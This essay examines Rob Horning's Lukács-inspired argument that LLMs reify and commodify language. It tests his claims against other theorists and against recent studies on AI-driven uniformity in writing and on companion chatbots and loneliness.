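Evidence from the programming company partly supports their argument. Its chief technology officer set a target in pull requests per engineer, and A Working Library uses that measure as an example of supervision without a supervisor. AI also raised output the most among managers, many of whom had written little code before, so more people could do the work. But He and colleagues report nothing about pay, and a wider pool of workers doesn't lower wages if demand for software grows just as fast.

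The clearest savings *The GenAI Divide* found came from ending outsourcing contracts, worth $2–10 million a year, and from cutting spending on outside creative agencies by 30%. The paper reports that companies made these savings without materially reducing their own workforces. The people who lost income mostly worked for somebody else, so a count of layoffs at the companies using AI would not include them.

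Managers can choose what to do with the gains. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's account of Demirer's research for MIT's business school, calls making teams smaller the "obvious first step." A company can then either cut staff or keep everyone and form more teams to take on more projects. Blix and Glimmer would expect most firms to cut staff because it is cheaper, and researchers can check this against payrolls.

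Their argument is easier to test than Horning's, but it covers less. It would be much weaker if applied to a firm whose staff kept their jobs and pay and went home early because AI had saved them time. Horning would presumably still object if they had saved that time by having AI write and read their messages to one another.

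## What does Horning think chatbots do to language and to their users?

In *The reified mind*, Horning asks what AI does to language and to the people who chat with it. The post has no date, but he cites MIT's 95% figure as recent, so he probably wrote it in August 2025 or soon afterwards. Most of the post applies Georg Lukács's 1923 essay "Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat" to LLMs.

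### Lukács on relations that look like things

Lukács began with Marx's analysis of the commodity. The price of a coat in a shop depends on what weavers, tailors and buyers do in relation to one another. None of them appear on the label, and the price seems to be a property of the coat, like its weight. In a passage that Horning quotes, Lukács writes that a relation between people "takes on the character of a thing" and so acquires a "phantom objectivity" that conceals the people.

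Marx mainly used this idea to explain how people misunderstand their economic circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg [György] Lukács*, Lukács made the "far more radical claim" that the commodity had come to shape all of society, including law, government and how people see themselves. He traced this to changes in work. When a factory splits a craft into small operations, each operation can go into many different products, and no worker makes a whole product. Machinery coordinates the workers, so the work no longer brings them together directly.

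Lukács thought workers also come to treat their own abilities as things they can "own" or "dispose of". A modern example might be a waiter who lists warmth on his CV and then has to show it to customers for eight hours a day. Lukács called the resulting attitude "contemplation", meaning that people adapt passively to society as if its rules were laws of nature.

Lukács, a communist, saw revolution as the remedy for reification. Workers would realise that they collectively produce the society that seems alien to them, and would remake it. Many critics have objected that this assumes a perfectly transparent society is possible, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also described resistance to reification as an endless struggle. Horning adopts Lukács's diagnosis but not his remedy. *The reified mind* names no group that could reverse the process, which is one reason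 the post is so bleak.

### From the factory to the chatbot

People gave words their meanings by using them with one another. Companies then trained LLMs on the written record, and in Horning's view the models "enclose and commodify" those meanings, as common land was once enclosed and made private property. The companies sell the results back to the public as "neutralized, finished language", which does a job without anyone having to speak. A chatbot's sentence has phantom objectivity because it seems to come from nowhere, although it depends on what millions of people have written.

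Horning thinks this language also changes the people who use it. He suggests that capital hopes sufficiently frozen language will have "a freezing effect on the people subjected to it", so that they stop using words to express "as yet unformulated things" and buy them ready-made. For example, a woman writing to tell her sister that work will keep her from coming home for Christmas may realize halfway through that work isn't the real reason. If she asks a chatbot to say that she is too busy, she may never find out. But a chatbot could also ask her a question that leads her to the real reason, and *The reified mind* doesn't consider uses like that.

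In the post's most extreme scenario, people are so deskilled that they no longer form desires in words, because an implant turns their brainwaves into sentences. Horning says only that this "may" happen, and he offers no evidence for it.

Other writers have also returned to Lukács because of AI. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* applies the same passage on phantom objectivity to LLMs, and Hudis (2026), in *Digital Reification and the Future of Critical Thought*, asks what Lukács can contribute to debates about the future of human thinking.

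### Can a model produce a new meaning?

Horning writes that models "don't 'generate' any new meanings". Mathematics seems to offer a clear counterexample. Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). There was no earlier proof for a model to copy. If a new meaning is a thought nobody has expressed before, AI has helped to produce one and Horning is wrong.

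He probably meant something else, since he describes meanings as "socially established". The proof did not change what "prime number" means, and in this sense a text creates no new meaning until people use it. But the same is true of human writers. A poet who coins a word hasn't established its meaning until others use it, and they could just as well adopt a word coined by a chatbot. So Horning's claim is false on the first reading, and on the second it doesn't distinguish models from people.

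His argument is stronger as a claim that chatbot text has no speaker behind it. Many philosophers think that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's intention to communicate. Mallory points out in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that widely accepted theories therefore imply that chatbot output is meaningless, even though people rely on it in customer service and healthcare and may sometimes be right to trust it over another person. Mallory proposes treating these exchanges as a kind of make-believe. Bunz (2026) also argues, in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, that the meaning LLMs calculate is fundamentally different from human meaning, however similar the two look.

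Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the absence of a speaker. Carrigan (2025), in *The most important book about LLMs that currently exists*, quotes Henry Farrell's summary of Weatherby's book *Language Machines*. Farrell writes that LLMs are "in some genuine sense creative without intentionality", which suggests that language can exist as a system independent of its speakers and form new combinations. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby describes a mistake he calls "remainder humanism", roughly the habit of defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do. He finds it in AI sceptics such as the linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky. Horning's sentence about new meanings comes close to the same mistake, and anyone who relies on it has to narrow their claim each time a model does something new.

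How much a missing speaker matters depends on what the words are for. It matters very little in a proof, because anyone with the training can check the steps, whoever or whatever wrote them. But a promise such as "I'll be there on Friday" is worth something only if someone is bound by it. Horning's argument is therefore much stronger for promises and apologies than for mathematics, and he weakens it by applying it to all language.

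### Print, advertising and "organic" language

To say that LLMs turn language into a commodity, Horning needs some idea of what language was before. He suggests that one might compare that earlier language to the "organic unities of pre-capitalist society" in Lukács. He allows that some readers may be "skeptical of this kind of talk", but argues that they can still imagine the opposite, a mechanised language that imprisons people. He also says that language itself may be a kind of reification, which LLMs increase "exponentially".

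Even the cautious version overstates the role of LLMs in the change. One reader replied to the post with a passage from *Orality and Literacy*, in which the scholar Walter J. Ong called the printed book the first product of an assembly line. Printers used replaceable parts three centuries before other manufacturers did, and Ong thought that print, rather than writing, "effectively reified the word".

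Literary Hub's *On the Rise of ChatGPT and the Industrialization of the Post-Meaning World* argues that most of the language people encounter is advertising, and that they don't expect all of it to have meaning. Its example is the McDonald's slogan "I'm lovin' it". English speakers had traditionally resisted using "love" in this continuous form, and as late as 2003 it was still a verb for lasting states. McDonald's changed how the word was used in order to sell hamburgers, nearly two decades before ChatGPT appeared.

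e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* makes the more general objection that there "never was a pretechnical human" for machines to corrupt. Horning should have some sympathy with this, because in *Reciprocal human investment* he made fun of people who imagine that AI is destroying a purer form of communication, and a comparison with organic unities encourages that fantasy.

LLMs still differ from earlier commodified language, in degree rather than in kind, but by quite a lot. Readers of a printed book or an advertisement take in words that somebody else wrote, while a chatbot also supplies the reader's side of the conversation. Greeting cards have long done this, but only for a few occasions, and everyone knows that the sender didn't write the verse. An LLM can also write the personal letter that goes inside the card.

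### Does AI make people write alike?

If Horning is right, language will lose its "qualitative components" and messages will convey "nothing idiosyncratic or individual" about their senders. Researchers can test at least part of this prediction.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an LLM however they liked, and had the other 45 write without one. Extensive use of the LLM was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But the participants decided how much to use it, and 12 of the 55 refused to let it generate any of their essay. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the LLM write, so the result doesn't prove that the LLM made anyone neutral.

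A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's revision. They gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models changed the meaning more than the students, whose revisions were small and went in various directions, and all the models shifted the essays in a similar direction, towards a kind of essay that none of the students had written. This happened even when the researchers asked only for corrections to grammar. One grammar edit changed a student's claim that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

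These were small, cheap models even at the time, newer ones may follow instructions better, and the result covers only one essay topic. But other research points to the same conclusion. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. This helps explain how uniformity can spread without anyone wanting it, because each writer gets a better story and people notice the similarity only when they read the stories together.

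Writing had started to become more uniform before LLMs, however. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well software could identify the native language of scientists writing in English. Accuracy dropped most in about 2016, around when neural machine translation arrived. The further drop after LLMs appeared was smaller and not statistically significant. But when the researchers had an LLM rewrite the papers, the native language became harder to detect in papers from every period. A scientist whose English no longer reveals her native language may consider this a benefit, especially if reviewers used to mark her down for writing like a non-native speaker.

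The trend also doesn't have to continue. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writers and their AI assistants. In the model, the long-run diversity of language depends on whether everyone shares the same assistant, whether the assistant's output feeds back into it, and whether it adapts to each user. These results come from simulations, not observations, but they suggest that the design of assistants greatly affects how diverse language remains.

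The heaviest users in the essay experiment were also significantly more likely to say that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. This complicates Horning's fear of a world in which it would "never occur to anyone" to use language for anything but alienated production, because these users noticed what they had lost. But they submitted the essays anyway, and Horning could reasonably answer that people can keep a habit they don't approve of.

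### A more hopeful Marxist reading

In *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, Wilrich Jeffrey Nieto also starts from Marx but reaches a different conclusion. Nieto borrows the sociologist Elena Esposito's theory that communication happens when the receiver finds meaning in a message, whether or not a sender intended any. Under this theory, an LLM can take part in communication without understanding anything. Nieto sees it as an example of what Marx called the "humanization of nature", in which people build their own abilities into the world around them. An LLM extends the human capacity to communicate, much as a walking stick extends the body.

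Nieto agrees with Horning that, under capitalism, companies turn "living language" into something they can measure and sell, writing becomes a matter of selecting and adjusting, and models tend to remove the ambiguity that people often want. But Nieto sees the problem as "the way meaning is redirected" by systems that serve profit, and denies that meaning has vanished. Users can still edit, ignore or deliberately depart from what a model offers. Nieto attributes alienation to who owns and controls the technology, and so argues that democratic control could end it. LLMs might then take over routine writing and leave people more time for each other.

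This gives Nieto a reason, missing from *The reified mind*, to change AI instead of only mourning its effects. It also accounts better for ordinary cases, such as a migrant who uses a chatbot to write a firm letter to her landlord. Calling the letter "taxidermy", Horning's word for what LLMs do to language, ignores the power she has gained.

But Nieto is vague about how users, developers and cultural workers would run such expensive systems together. New owners also might not solve the problem. If models make writing uniform because everyone consults the same statistical summary of past writing, a cooperative's model might do the same. All three models in the experiment with student essays came from large companies, so the results can't be used to separate the effect of ownership from that of the technique. Comparing them with a model that its users had trained and governed would help decide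 between Nieto and Horning.

### Company without the risk

Horning thinks chatbot users enjoy being separated from one another, which Lukács's factory workers presumably did not. He says the "ideological training module" he describes entertains users while they practise treating language as a product they can order. He had taken a different view in *Reciprocal human investment* in 2024, writing that the danger was that people wouldn't be able to shut chatbots up, not that they would find them "adequately informative or emotionally satisfying".

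Horning's later view, that people enjoy being trained by chatbots, is easier to defend than his earlier view that they are being harangued. jasmi.news' *AI friends too cheap to meter* objects to critics who write as if companies were forcing chatbots on everyone, when "Most people use AI because they like it." Only his later view is compatible with that objection.

In another post, "And you twist the darkness in your fingers", Horning suggests why people might not admit to wanting the company. Its opening, which Reletter reproduces, says that chatbots may turn "seeking information" into "an alibi for an experience of risk-free simulated sociality". Someone who asks a chatbot at midnight about the history of lighthouses can say he was looking something up, while also getting an attentive reply from something that won't be bored or ask for anything in return. Interviews in Data & Society's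 *All the Lonely People* support part of this. The recurring answer to when people used chatbots was "When I'm alone", and some participants described them as a refuge from relentless expectations.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time chatting ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started on these measures.

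Heavy users who were given impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, became more dependent than those who chose freely, which fits the idea of an alibi surprisingly well. But their time with other people also declined less, which a reader of Horning would not expect. And because Fang and colleagues assigned the impersonal topics, the experiment can't show whether people choose factual questions as a pretext.

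The main finding is also limited because participants chose how long to chat, so people whose lives were getting lonelier may have chatted more. The study had no group without a chatbot. The effects were small, and average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a comparison group. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their relationships. That measure combined good and bad effects, so a larger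 impact was not necessarily harmful.

In an earlier week-long experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session. On most days they also felt less lonely than a control group, although loneliness fell in that group too. These experiments give little support to the idea that a few minutes of use a day isolates people. None lasted more than a month, so they can't rule out that years of heavy use would.

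Horning expects companies to turn against human conversation because it "threatens to decommodify" language. Friends who invent a private joke create a new meaning for free, and nobody can charge them for using it. A reader commenting on Horning's post thinks the campaign he predicts was "completed long ago", and blames the popular advice to "cut off toxic people", which, taken literally, would mean cutting off everyone. If the reader is right, chatbot companies don't need to attack human relationships, and can even praise friendship in their advertisements while selling an alternative to people who already find their friends hard work.
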